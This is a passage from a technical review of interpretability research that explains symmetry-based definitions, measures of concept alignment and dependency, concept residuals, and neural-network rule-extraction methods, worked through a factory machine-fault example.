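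This symmetry also excludes a decision tree that works on pixels, even a short one. Such a tree might check whether pixel 57 is black and then whether pixel 32 is white. The user can follow every step without learning anything in her own terms, because the conditions, like those in Hayashi's rules for handwritten digits, aren't concepts she has. A tree that tests temperature and vibration can satisfy Barbiero and colleagues' symmetry if those are the engineer's concepts.

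Their preferred design is a concept bottleneck model. One part predicts human-named concepts, such as "has a loop", from the raw input, and another part predicts the output from those concepts alone. They say in the position paper that this design satisfies concept-closure invariance "by construction". That seems too generous, because the design only guarantees that the model has a variable labelled "has a loop". The variable has to be trained to switch on for the right pictures, and training can fail. The wider team's later theory, which has three symmetries and measures for them, treats these models as only encouraged to match human concepts.

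### Structural invariance

Structural invariance requires the model to come from a class of models that the user can reason about. Two people who understand all of a model's concepts may still differ in whether they can reason about how it combines them. Structural properties include linearity (each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount) and monotonicity (raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction).

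The formal statement uses a functor to map each interpretable model to one of the user's mental models. A functor preserves composition, so if two interpretable models chain together into a larger one, their mental counterparts chain together in the same way. Both collections belong to the larger collection of probabilistic models, and the diagram commutes if each interpretable model and its mental counterpart correspond to the same probabilistic model, which means that they compute the same thing.

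The team's XOR example compares a student and a researcher. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Imagine a machine that develops a fault when exactly one of its two valves is open:

| Valve A open (c₁) | Valve B open (c₂) | Fault (XOR) | Best the student can do: c₁ + c₂ | Researcher: c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
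| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The student thinks only in linear models of the form w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b. The top row of the table requires b to be 0, and the next two rows then require both weights to be 1. The formula then gives 2 in the last row, where the answer is 0. Other values for the weights and b can correct that row only by making another row wrong. The researcher's mental models also include products of conditions, and subtracting 2c₁c₂ corrects the last row without changing the others. So the same model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, although both know what an open valve is. The team also describes a single-concept version, in which the student thinks only in straight lines and the researcher can also use quadratic curves.

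A real student could memorise four rows or learn the phrase "exactly one valve". The example works because it stipulates what the student can think. The definition does the same, since Barbiero and colleagues assume that the structural properties of the user's mental models are given. They don't propose a way to identify those properties for, say, a maintenance engineer with 20 years of experience, whose mental models surely vary from one machine to the next.

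Structural invariance excludes concept models that use an unrestricted neural network to map concepts to the output. It also excludes sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many rarely active features, because the relations between those features can take any form. The team argues that monotonicity is critical in medical risk scoring, and that an unconstrained deep network is therefore not interpretable there, however accurate it is. The position paper assumes this requirement, though there is separate evidence that experts want monotonic rules.

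### How much smaller the check becomes

For the 10-by-10 picture, suppose that the prediction depends on only ten yes-or-no features. The numbers below are invented, apart from the starting point:

| What the checker can rely on | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the pixels | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| Ten features hold all the relevant information | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| The ten features are also concepts the user knows | 1,024, now described in words |
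| The model and the user's mental model are also linear | 11 |

Concept-closure invariance doesn't reduce the number of cases, but without it a person would have no way to work through them. The final drop happens because a linear formula with ten inputs has only ten weights and a constant. If two such formulas agree when every concept is absent and in the ten cases where exactly one is present, they agree everywhere. Linearity alone would give most of the reduction, since a linear model over all 100 raw pixels would need only 101 checks, but the user would have no concepts for the pixels.

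*Foundations of Interpretable Models* proves that a check can take fewer steps than going through the full table if the model compresses its inputs without losing relevant information and the translation is sound. But this shortens only the check of the step from concepts to output. Someone still has to establish that the model assigns "has a loop" to the right pictures, and concept closure requires this for every object the concept covers, which again means a huge number of pictures. In practice, the paper explains, researchers train the model to bring its concepts close to reference labels, which can show that the two usually match on a sample. Checking the concepts themselves looks like the weakest part of the case that the symmetries make interpretability checkable. This problem matters less for the factory, where sensors already measure temperature and vibration, than for a model that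 has to find its concepts in images.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and actionability

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretable models as those that satisfy all four symmetries. They also describe how to build such models from probability tables that connect concepts, an operation that copies a concept so that several tables can use it, and an operation that drops an unneeded concept. These parts can run one after another or side by side. The machine-fault rule can be built this way, as a table that takes "hot" and "shaking" as inputs and gives "fault" a probability of 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise.

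Three ways of using a probabilistic model can be treated as one operation, Bayesian inversion, which uses Bayes' rule to reason from an observation back to whatever could have produced it.

Alignment matches the model's concepts to a person's. An expert labels some cases, such as which machines count as hot. Alignment then computes, from those labels, the parameter values that make the model's concept agree with them.

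An intervention changes the value of a concept. The model's own estimate serves as the prior, the person's information serves as the evidence, and Bayes' rule combines them. Suppose that the model puts the probability that a shaking machine is hot at 90%, because of a faulty sensor. The engineer's handheld thermometer, which is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, shows that the machine is cool. The new probability is:

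P(hot | reads cool) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

The predicted probability of a fault also falls from 90% to 32%, since the machine is certainly shaking. If the engineer trusts her thermometer completely, its reading replaces the model's estimate and the probability of "hot" becomes 0. Researchers call this a ground-truth intervention. In a do-intervention, she sets the concept to any value she chooses, true or not, to see how the prediction changes.

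A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened to a particular case. To answer it, the modeller moves all the randomness into hidden source variables and takes three steps, here for a vibrating machine that ran hot and failed:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden variables from what happened. In the worked example, 60 of the 63 hot machines that failed had old bearings, so this one probably did too (95%).
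2. Action: copy the model, keep the inferred hidden variables, and set the temperature in the copy to "cool".
3. Prediction: run the copy. In the worked example heat is harmless, so the machine still fails.

The extracted rule gives the opposite answer. It has no variable for the bearings, and it predicts that a cool machine never has a fault, so the same three steps imply that cooling would have prevented the fault. Both calculations are correct for the model they start from. But the four symmetries do not guarantee that a model's structure matches the causes at work in the factory, so the rule could satisfy all four and still lead the engineer to buy fans that would not help.

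Barbiero and colleagues derive actionability in one sentence, as a "direct consequence" of alignment, interventions and counterfactuals, and cite earlier work on feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations. Their framework implies that a user can correct the model's concepts and ask it what-if questions, but not that she can act on the answers. For example, a bank could ask what the model would predict for a customer who was ten years younger, and get a valid counterfactual that no one can act on. The property they derive is therefore much weaker than providing an explanation that leads to a decision, and weaker even than providing action rules, which at least separate what people can change from what they can't.

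### Objections and replies

The position paper includes three objections to its own thesis, one of them from Kevin Murphy. He concluded in a 2023 machine learning textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Researchers have proposed long lists of desirable properties, and what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. The team replies that a definition can be universal in form and still refer to a particular user. Inference equivariance, concept-closure invariance and structural invariance all refer to the user's words and mental models.

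The reply is partly right, because a definition of "fits" for shoes can be universal even though feet differ. But a shoemaker can measure a foot, and nobody has shown how to measure the set of mental models that the definition of interpretability requires, so Murphy's doubt may still apply to that set.

Another objection is that symmetries may not be enough. Researchers have no agreed formal account of some properties, such as simplicity, and may yet discover others that need a different framework. Barbiero and colleagues answer that they designed the four symmetries to capture properties already under discussion, and that others can add to them or refine them. For example, they suggest that sparsity and modularity follow from information invariance, and that faithfulness follows from concept closure. They mostly state these derivations without proving them, and they close by calling on researchers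 to prioritize formal validation. The claim that four symmetries suffice is also hard to refute, because they can always answer a counterexample by adding another symmetry.

They also consider whether the mathematics will put off interpretability researchers, many of whom don't know category theory. They accept that rigour makes the work less accessible, but reply that each symmetry has an intuitive meaning and an example that people can follow without the formalism. This is the easiest objection to answer, because the digit and XOR examples do convey the main ideas, and an engineer who uses a model never needs to see the diagrams.

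Two tougher objections came from outside researchers. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want researchers to state their claims about a model's inner workings in the language of causal inference, and to establish whether the evidence is enough to identify a single answer. They regard symmetries as a useful complement. Symmetries specify which changes an explanation should hold under, while their approach specifies which explanations cannot be distinguished using the evidence.

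They object, however, that the symmetry framework leaves unclear how a violation causes a concrete failure. A tree over pixels, for example, violates concept-closure invariance, but its users might mispredict the model, miss a bias in it, or come to no harm. A designer choosing between two imperfect models needs to know which violation is worse, and the position paper only disqualifies both.

Their remaining objection is that the framework risks a streetlight effect, named after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If researchers accept only explanations in terms of human concepts, they may overlook structure that affects the model's behavior but has no human name. The factory's network might have picked up a rhythm in the vibration that no engineer has a word for. A model restricted to "hot" and "shaking" would lose that rhythm, and the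 engineers would lose the chance to learn something new from it. Joshi and colleagues point out that people have learned from a model in this way in chess, where concepts that researchers interpreted from a model have helped grandmasters improve.

Neither objection has had a direct reply. The June revision of the position paper doesn't cite Joshi and colleagues, nor does *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which presents the later theory with three symmetries. The later paper does partly connect violations to failures, by matching dozens of existing methods to the symmetries they lack and describing some of the consequences. For instance, researchers who discover a network's features without using human labels may have to match those features to human concepts again for each new version of the network.

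*The Standard Interpretable Model* answers the streetlight objection less fully. It acknowledges that named concepts rarely contain everything a task requires, and adds a separate component that lets the model use the rest. This can recover lost accuracy, but it doesn't tell the engineers what the unnamed rhythm is. The paper also leaves open whether its symmetries cover everything that matters for interpretability, and leaves it to user studies to test whether people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

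## Measuring whether a rule model meets the symmetries

The four conditions in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* work mainly as pass-or-fail tests. The Standard Interpretable Model, a later theory from Barbiero and colleagues (June 2026), has three symmetries and adds a formula to measure how badly a model violates each.

### Three premises about the user

The theory starts from an idealized reader, the "bounded formal user". This person has a fixed vocabulary, can judge how well each word fits a case, and has limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to them if it meets three premises:

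- Concept alignment: the model and the user agree on what each word means. If the engineer considers one machine hotter than another, the model must rank them the same way.
- Output–concept dependency: the prediction changes only if a shared concept changes. Two machines that are equally hot and shake equally hard must get the same prediction.
- Hypothesis space alignment: the model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions may be well formed, but nobody could use it.

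Barbiero and colleagues present the theory as a template. Different premises about the user lead to different symmetries, much as changing Euclid's postulates leads to a different geometry. Every score below therefore depends on how the designer described the user in advance.

### The three formulas

To measure concept alignment, take one word, such as "hot", and two cases. Let Δu be the change in the user's score from one case to the other, and Δm the change in the model's score. The constraint is:

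1[Δu > 0] · γ(Δm) = 0

The first factor is 1 if the user's score rises and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 0 if the model's score also rises, and positive if it stays the same or falls. Only the order of the scores matters, so the engineer can think in degrees Celsius while the model uses a different scale.

The network has an inner unit that responds to old bearings but is labeled "hot". The label is right for 185 of the 210 strongly vibrating machines. The engineer considers 90 of these machines hot and 120 cool, which gives 90 × 120 = 10,800 pairs of one hot and one cool machine. The unit ranks a pair correctly only when the hot machine has old bearings and the cool one has new bearings, which is the case for 75 × 110 = 8,250 pairs. So it violates the constraint in 24% of pairs, although only 12% of its labels are wrong.

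The formula for output–concept dependency uses gradients. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each input rises. If the output depends only on the concepts, its gradients must lie within the directions that the concepts' gradients cover:

1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / rank(∇f) = 0

Q_c is a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the concept gradients, and Q_f does the same for the output. The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries, and the rank is the number of independent directions in the output's gradients. Suppose the network reads a machine's vibration, its temperature and the age of its bearings:

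1. "Shaking" depends only on vibration and "hot" only on temperature, so their gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These already have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they form Q_c.
2. The output rises equally with all three inputs, so its gradient is (1, 1, 1). Dividing by its length, √3, gives Q_f. The rank is 1.
3. The overlap of Q_f with each concept direction is 1/√3, and the two squares add up to 2/3.
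4. The violation is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A third of the squared gradient points along the bearings' age, which neither concept covers. A violation of 0 means the same in any units, but values between 0 and 1 depend on the units. If the factory recorded age in months instead of years, the last entry of the gradient would shrink to 1/12 and the violation to 1/289, or 0.3%, for the same network. The violation also tends to fall as the vocabulary grows. With a third concept that tracks the bearings' age, the concepts would cover all three directions and any output would have a violation of 0.

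For hypothesis space alignment, the designer needs a description of the functions that the user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues describe a class of functions by a transformation that leaves every member unchanged. For straight lines, the transformation replaces the value at c with the average of the values a step δ to either side. The line f(c) = c stays the same, but f(c) = c² becomes c² + δ², so it falls outside the class. The constraint is:

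‖K(c, f)‖ = 0

K measures the change the transformation makes. For very small steps in the straight-line case, K becomes the second derivative, which is zero only where a function doesn't curve.

Rules fit a class that Barbiero and colleagues call piecewise constant, in which the output changes only when a concept crosses a boundary. The user fixes the boundaries. If the engineer sets hers at 7 mm/s and 80 °C, an extracted rule with a temperature threshold of 65 °C would fall outside her class.

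### Penalties and architectures

A designer can impose the constraints by adding the violations to what the model minimizes in training:

prediction error + λ₁ · (misaligned concepts) + λ₂ · (dependence on anything else) + λ₃ · (departure from the class)

Larger weights λ penalize violations more heavily. The penalty works for any model with usable gradients, but it encourages the symmetries without guaranteeing them. The alternative is to build a constraint into the architecture so that training cannot break it. A concept bottleneck model does this for output–concept dependency, because its last part receives only concept scores.

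Barbiero and colleagues compared the two approaches against an ordinary small network on artificial data. In the concept alignment test, the ordinary network came closest to the human scores on average but put the most pairs in the wrong order. In the dependency test, they applied the penalty at a single point. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the penalized network did as well at that point as the one with the built-in constraint, but elsewhere its output still varied in ways the concept didn't explain.

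Concept alignment is the hardest constraint to build in. The proposed architecture searches for a direction in the input space that raises the score in every pair the user has ranked. The proof covers only the training pairs and requires the differences between paired cases to be linearly independent. With two sensor readings, it therefore covers at most two pairs. According to Barbiero and colleagues, how to build in concept alignment efficiently at scale is an open question.

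### Why hard rules need a different check

The dependency formula fails for the rule "IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND temperature > 80 °C THEN fault". As *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains for decision trees, each split is a step whose gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. A machine at 9 mm/s and 85 °C gets the same prediction if it warms or cools slightly, so the output's gradient is zero, its rank is 0, and the formula divides 0 by 0. Barbiero and colleagues' proof assumes a rank above zero, so it doesn't cover hard rules.

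The symmetry behind the formula still makes sense for rules. But it concerns only transformations close to a given case, and that makes it far too easy for a rule to pass. Even a rule about the bearings' age would give almost every machine the same prediction tomorrow as today. The check therefore needs changes large enough to cross a threshold:

1. Pick a machine and note whether it is hot and whether it is shaking.
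2. Find another machine with the same two answers that differs in other ways, such as having new bearings instead of old ones.
3. See whether the model gives both the same prediction.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and report the share in which the predictions differ.

Finite changes can also replace the gradient. *RbX* (2022) describes a method that compares a model's output a fixed step above and below a case, and averages over slightly shifted copies of the case to smooth out jumps. The result depends on the step size. With a step of 0.1 °C, the method would detect the 80 °C threshold for a shaking machine at 79.95 °C but not for one at 75 °C.

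### The machine-fault rule and two variants

The three premises separate the original rule from two variants, one that uses a hidden unit of the network as a literal and one with forty literals:

| Rule | Concept alignment | Output–concept dependency | Hypothesis space alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND temperature > 80 °C THEN fault | Met, if the sensors work | Met | Met |
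| IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND unit 12 > 0.4 THEN fault | Met for vibration; unit 12 has no word to compare it with | Broken | Met for vibration |
| Forty literals joined by AND, all in the engineer's vocabulary | Met, if the sensors work | Met | Broken |

In the hidden-unit variant, two machines that look identical in the engineer's terms can get different predictions because unit 12 differs. An analyst could label the unit "hot" so that the rule contains only words the engineer knows. But if the unit actually responds to old bearings, the label only moves the violation to another premise, concept alignment, which then fails in 24% of pairs.

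The forty-literal rule violates hypothesis space alignment as the premise defines it, but it satisfies the piecewise-constant formula because its output changes only when a concept crosses a boundary. Barbiero and colleagues also describe a sparse class, for which the designer must name in advance the concepts that the output ignores. Anyone who wants to limit rules to, say, five literals of any kind has to add that limit separately, and the theory doesn't specify a number.

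In their comparison of existing methods, Barbiero and colleagues rate decision trees as failing all three symmetries, even though a piecewise-constant class suits trees. The reason they give is that a tree assumes its inputs are already concepts the user shares. Where that assumption fails, as it does for pixels, the other two symmetries fail too, because they refer to concepts. This rating applies to trees as a general method, not to a particular tree that tests readings from working sensors.

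### Tests on pre-trained models

Some researchers use large pre-trained models to label concepts that no sensor measures, such as whether a picture "has a loop". Barbiero and colleagues tested three vision-language models, CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, on the word "red". They made copies of a handwritten digit with steadily more red in them. For CLIP, they measured how well each image matched the word. They asked the other two models which of two images was redder and took the majority of three answers. The models' rankings differed from each other in most cases and departed significantly from the true order. The answers from Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also depend on which image came first.

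The researchers then corrected Moondream2's ranking without retraining it. They sorted example images by redness, matched each test image to the nearest example in the model's internal representation, and ranked the test images in the order of their matches. The new ranking was perfect, so the model had encoded redness well enough, and the failure probably arose when it turned that encoding into answers. But the correction relied on knowing the correct order of the examples, which is easy for redness and much harder for a concept such as "suspicious lesion".

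They applied the dependency formula to language models and their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out alongside its answer. For Qwen2.5, the violation was consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the prediction depended largely on information missing from the written reasoning.

Steerling-8B did much better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built this model around a library of over 33,000 named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues found that the violation fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active named concepts, about 1.5% of the total. (The scores in this test appear to be square roots of the formula's values; on that scale the engineer's 1/3 would be 0.58.) Since 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect, the team also switched off all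 but 16. The predictions then depended on exactly those 16, but became less accurate.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to the model's output. That figure includes about 100,000 concepts the model discovered on its own, so it doesn't measure how much human-defined concepts contribute.

### Is the accuracy trade-off an artefact of design?

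Barbiero and colleagues say their most important finding is that a model can satisfy the symmetries and still compute anything an opaque network can. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". But their own theory implies that making a model interpretable can reduce its accuracy. Concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the inputs they come from, and a restricted class of functions may not use all of that information. If the bearings' age matters and the engineer's only concepts are "hot" and "shaking", a model limited to those concepts will make mistakes that the network avoids.

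Their solution is the separate component for whatever the named concepts leave out, which they call a residual. They set two requirements for it:

- Isolation: the residual must not affect how the concept part learns. In training, the designer blocks the residual's error signal from reaching the concept part, which therefore learns exactly what it would have learned alone.
- Consistency: changing a concept must shift the full model's score by as much as it shifts the concept part's score.

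Suppose a score above 0 means "fault". For a hot, shaking machine, the concept part contributes +2, and a residual that responds to a rhythm in the vibration contributes −3. The total is −1, so the model predicts no fault. If the engineer sets "hot" to "no", the concept part falls by 3 and so does the total, as consistency requires. But with "hot" still set to "yes", the concept part alone would have predicted a fault, and nothing in her vocabulary explains why the full model did not.

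To test the idea, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, with 623 automatically extracted concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They compared an opaque model with four concept-based ones. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. They also measured how strongly the next-token prediction responded when they changed a concept:

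| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Reference | Does not apply |
| Concepts only | Over ten times the reference | Baseline |
| Concepts plus unconstrained residual | Within a small factor of the reference | About a third of the baseline |
| Concepts plus Steerling-style residual | Within a small factor of the reference | Weakest of the four, with a different way of changing concepts |
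| Concepts plus isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About twice that of the unconstrained residual |
| The same model with its residual off | Similar to concepts only | Same as with the residual on |

The isolated residual is an improvement because it makes the model much more fluent while still letting people steer it through its concepts. When the researchers switched a group of concepts on, related words were more than twice as probable as when the group was off. The abstract says such models "match" opaque ones, but the results section says only that residuals close most of the gap. The model with the isolated residual is also 43% larger than the opaque one, with 6.02 million parameters against 4.21 million.

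The larger problem is that the residual responds to input changes that leave every concept unchanged. When the residual is on, the model therefore violates output–concept dependency as Barbiero and colleagues define it, although they list the symmetry as built in. Switching the residual off restores the symmetry but raises perplexity to over ten times that of the opaque model. One training run thus yields an accurate model and an interpretable one, but no model that is both. An engineer who keeps an extracted rule next to the original network is in much the same position.

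*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much models rely on such a component, which it calls a sidechannel. (Marra is also an author of the Standard Interpretable Model.) Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same when the sidechannel no longer carries information about the case. Computing the score doesn't require gradients, so it works for hard rules. For 1,000 test cases, the paper's inequality gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the paper reports 2.

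Models trained only for accuracy used the sidechannel even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts already identified both digits. Penalizing the sidechannel made the more flexible models stop using it, with little loss of accuracy.

Debot and Marra also show that a model can choose a readable rule in an opaque way. One of their models, the Concept Memory Reasoner, learns a list of logic rules, but a neural network selects which rule to apply to each case. In a factory version, the engineer could read "IF hot AND shaking THEN fault" and still not know why the network picked that rule over one that always predicts a fault. When they gave the model rules from a decision tree and penalized the sidechannel, both its accuracy and its independence on the addition task were nearly perfect.

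On photographs of celebrities, where the named attributes don't determine the answer, independence generally reduced accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. A linear model's accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, and its weights shifted from unnamed features towards attributes such as "gray hair". Madsen and colleagues likewise report a small drop in performance that doesn't grow with scale, and average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, Steerling-8B also has a residual and unlabelled concepts.

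The trade-off looks like an artefact of design only when the concepts contain all the relevant information and the permitted functions are flexible enough to use it.

Barbiero and colleagues' experiments had no human participants. In the test of "red", a known order of colours took the place of the user, and an automatic pipeline supplied the concepts for the language models. The researchers argue that, once the premises are fixed, whether a model meets them is a mathematical question that doesn't need a user study. Testing whether the premises describe real engineers would still require one.

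### Whether an explanation respects the model's own symmetries

The Standard Interpretable Model compares a model with its user, while Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, compare an explanation with the model it explains. Their example is a network that detects abnormal heartbeats and gives the same answer if the recording starts a moment later. An explanation that names the most influential training examples should then stay the same, which they call explanation invariance. A map of the important moments should shift with the recording, which they call explanation equivariance.

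For an explanation e of a case x, and a set G of transformations that leave the model's prediction unchanged, the scores are:

invariance = average over g in G of s(e(gx), e(x))

equivariance = average over g in G of s(e(gx), g e(x))

Here gx is the transformed case, g e(x) is the explanation transformed in the matching way, and s measures similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose an explanation marks which of three concepts are present in a vibration recording, and we compute it from four starting points, including the original. All three marks match the original explanation for two of the starting points, and two marks match for the other two. The invariance is (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.83. If the network's prediction is the same for all four, the error is in the explanation.

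Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanation methods on heart recordings, molecules, 3D shapes, text and images, and several popular methods failed. For example, Gradient Shap compares the input with a random baseline that does not respect the symmetry, so shifting a picture of a T-shirt changed the map of important pixels even though the prediction was identical. Methods that find concepts in a network's inner layers were reliable only on layers that were invariant. Averaging an explanation over all the transformations makes it exactly invariant but requires computing it many times. Crabbé and van der Schaar also warn that a method that is robust for a perfectly invariant model may fail for an approximately invariant one.

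The test has limited use for most rule models. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data because a row of readings such as 9 mm/s and 85 °C has no structure to shift or rotate. If the engineer's network read the raw vibration signal, she could use the test to check that the rule extracted for a recording cites the same conditions wherever the recording starts. A high score would not mean the rule is informative, since an explanation that cited "vibration" for every machine would be perfectly invariant.

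## Computational tests of extracted rules

Papers that introduce an extraction method rarely test it for symmetries. They usually report fidelity, accuracy, the number and length of the rules, and extraction time, none of which requires a domain expert to measure.

### From queries to hidden layers

TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) treats the network as a black box and grows a decision tree on its predictions. Where past cases are scarce, it generates extra ones and has the network label them. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) explains that such sampling helps with parts of the network's behaviour that the training data cover badly. If the factory had records of only four machines that shook violently while cool, TREPAN could generate hundreds more.

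Querying can fail even on simple problems. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) made 1,000 artificial cases, each with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds up to 1, much like the fault that occurs when exactly one valve is open. The other eight numbers are irrelevant. A network learned this with 96.6% accuracy, but a decision tree fitted to its predictions found no rules and had a fidelity of 53%, about the same as guessing. Trees pick one condition at a time, and neither of the first two numbers predicts the answer on its own.

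Their method, ECLAIRE, gets around this by using the network's hidden layers, which may already have combined the two numbers:

1. Run the training cases through the network, and record its predictions and the activity of every hidden unit.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's units, and turn the tree into rules. One might be "IF unit 3 > 0.4 AND unit 7 ≤ 0.1 THEN fault".
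3. Mark each case by whether the whole IF part of that rule holds. Fit another tree that predicts the mark from the original inputs, such as temperature and vibration.
4. Turn every path that ends in "holds" into a rule for "fault". Pool the rules from all layers and let them vote on each new case.

The final rules refer only to the network's inputs. Two older methods, DeepRED and REM-D, replace conditions on hidden units one at a time, so the number of rules multiplies. If a rule has three conditions and each turns into four smaller rules, combining them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. ECLAIRE avoids this multiplication by replacing the three conditions together.

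On the artificial problem, ECLAIRE reached a fidelity of 91.4% with 87 rules on average. REM-D used 3,337 rules and an improved version of DeepRED used 9,150, both with lower fidelity. Even 87 rules is a lot for a problem that a person could solve with two rules and a default.

The other five tasks came from medicine, particle physics and letter recognition. In this table, "querying" means a tree fitted to the network's predictions:

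| Task | Querying: fidelity | Querying: rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: accuracy | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: literals per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour subtype by protein staining | 93.0% | 22 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 48 | 2.8 |
| Breast tumour subtype by tissue structure | 89.3% | 13 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 30 | 2.5 |
| Particle physics, 19,020 cases | 85.4% | 58 | 87.4% | 84.6% | 396 | 3.8 |
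| Particle physics, 130,065 cases | 94.1% | 151 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 1,485 | 5.8 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 60.3% | 468 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 5.4 |

The paper mainly compares ECLAIRE with DeepRED and REM-D, and ECLAIRE does well against both. The evidence that it improves on plain querying is much weaker. On the medical and physics tasks, its fidelity is 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher than querying's, but it needs two to ten times as many rules. It does worse than querying on the letters, although a variant that also uses the original inputs in step 2 reached 64.7%. The largest extraction took 49 minutes on a 2016 laptop, compared with a minute and a half for querying.

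The scores for tissue structure also overstate performance. One subtype accounts for 91.3% of those tumours, so a rule that always predicted it would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's 30 rules. ECLAIRE does score higher than querying on AUC (77.4% against 72.5%), which measures how well a model ranks cases and is less sensitive to such imbalance.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think practitioners could easily inspect a set of fewer than 50 rules, but they didn't ask any practitioners. Each literal in the tumour rules is a threshold on the activity of one gene, which may mean something to a cancer biologist but very little to a surgeon.

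### Programs that keep the hidden units

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) keep the hidden units in the explanation. Their system first fits rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. It then fits rules that predict each condition in those rules from the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the inputs. It writes the result as an answer set program, a type of logic program in which "not" means that a statement cannot be derived from the program.

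Their worked example is a small network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. The extracted program has six rules, which amount to this:

- The answer is "no" if unit 0 in the second layer is at most −0.372. Otherwise it is "yes".
- Unit 0 in the second layer is at most −0.372 if unit 1 in the first layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- Unit 1 in the first layer is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

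A patient reader can follow the chain and conclude that the answer is "no" when the inputs are equal. But the middle steps refer to hidden units, so they have the same problem as the condition "unit 12 > 0.4" in the variant of the machine-fault rule.

Trieu and Son tested the system only on artificial data. On ECLAIRE's problem with ten random numbers, their best program was 94.0% accurate and the network it came from was 96.3% accurate. On a harder version, where three of the numbers matter, the best program was 83.4% accurate and its network 91.9%. A decision tree trained directly on the data was 84.4% accurate on the first problem and 52.3% on the second.

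They define fidelity as the program's accuracy divided by the network's, whereas the term usually means how often the two agree. The engineer's rule is right 88% of the time and the network 91%, so the rule's fidelity would be 97% by this definition, although the two agree on only 94% of cases. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would score 100% but could disagree on a fifth of cases.

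The paper doesn't count the rules. It notes that a program grows in proportion to the network, which could make it hard to inspect by eye. Trieu and Son counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the program for the harder problem, found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances, and cut the hidden layer from 128 units to 10. The smaller network was just as accurate, at 92.1%. The extracted program did lead to a decision, but one for the network's developer that required no domain knowledge.

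### Evolved rule sets

NeuroRule, from Kodavanti and colleagues, treats the network as a black box. It keeps a population of 100 rule sets, scores each by its agreement with the network, and recombines and mutates the better ones for 200 generations. The literals refer to the network's inputs, here medical measurements and health data. They can be simple thresholds or involve multiples, powers and comparisons between two inputs.

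When agreement was the only goal, the rule sets were long. For heart disease, they averaged 132 conditions when the network had learned from the middle 80% of the data. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets, the average fell to 7 conditions with hardly any change in accuracy.

For breast cancer, the average fell to 1.5 conditions per rule set, little more than a single threshold and a default. The researchers had kept the cases with extreme values out of the network's training. On those cases, the rule sets were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%.

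This is excellent for anyone who wants a short and accurate rule, but poor as an explanation of the network. A rule set that is right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network must disagree with it on at least 16.6% of cases, so its fidelity is at most 83.4%. The paper doesn't report a fidelity score or print any of the medical rules, so a doctor can't tell whether the one or two conditions that remain make clinical sense.

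### Networks that become formulas

A different approach is to train the network so that it ends up as a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1:

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

NOT x = 1 − x

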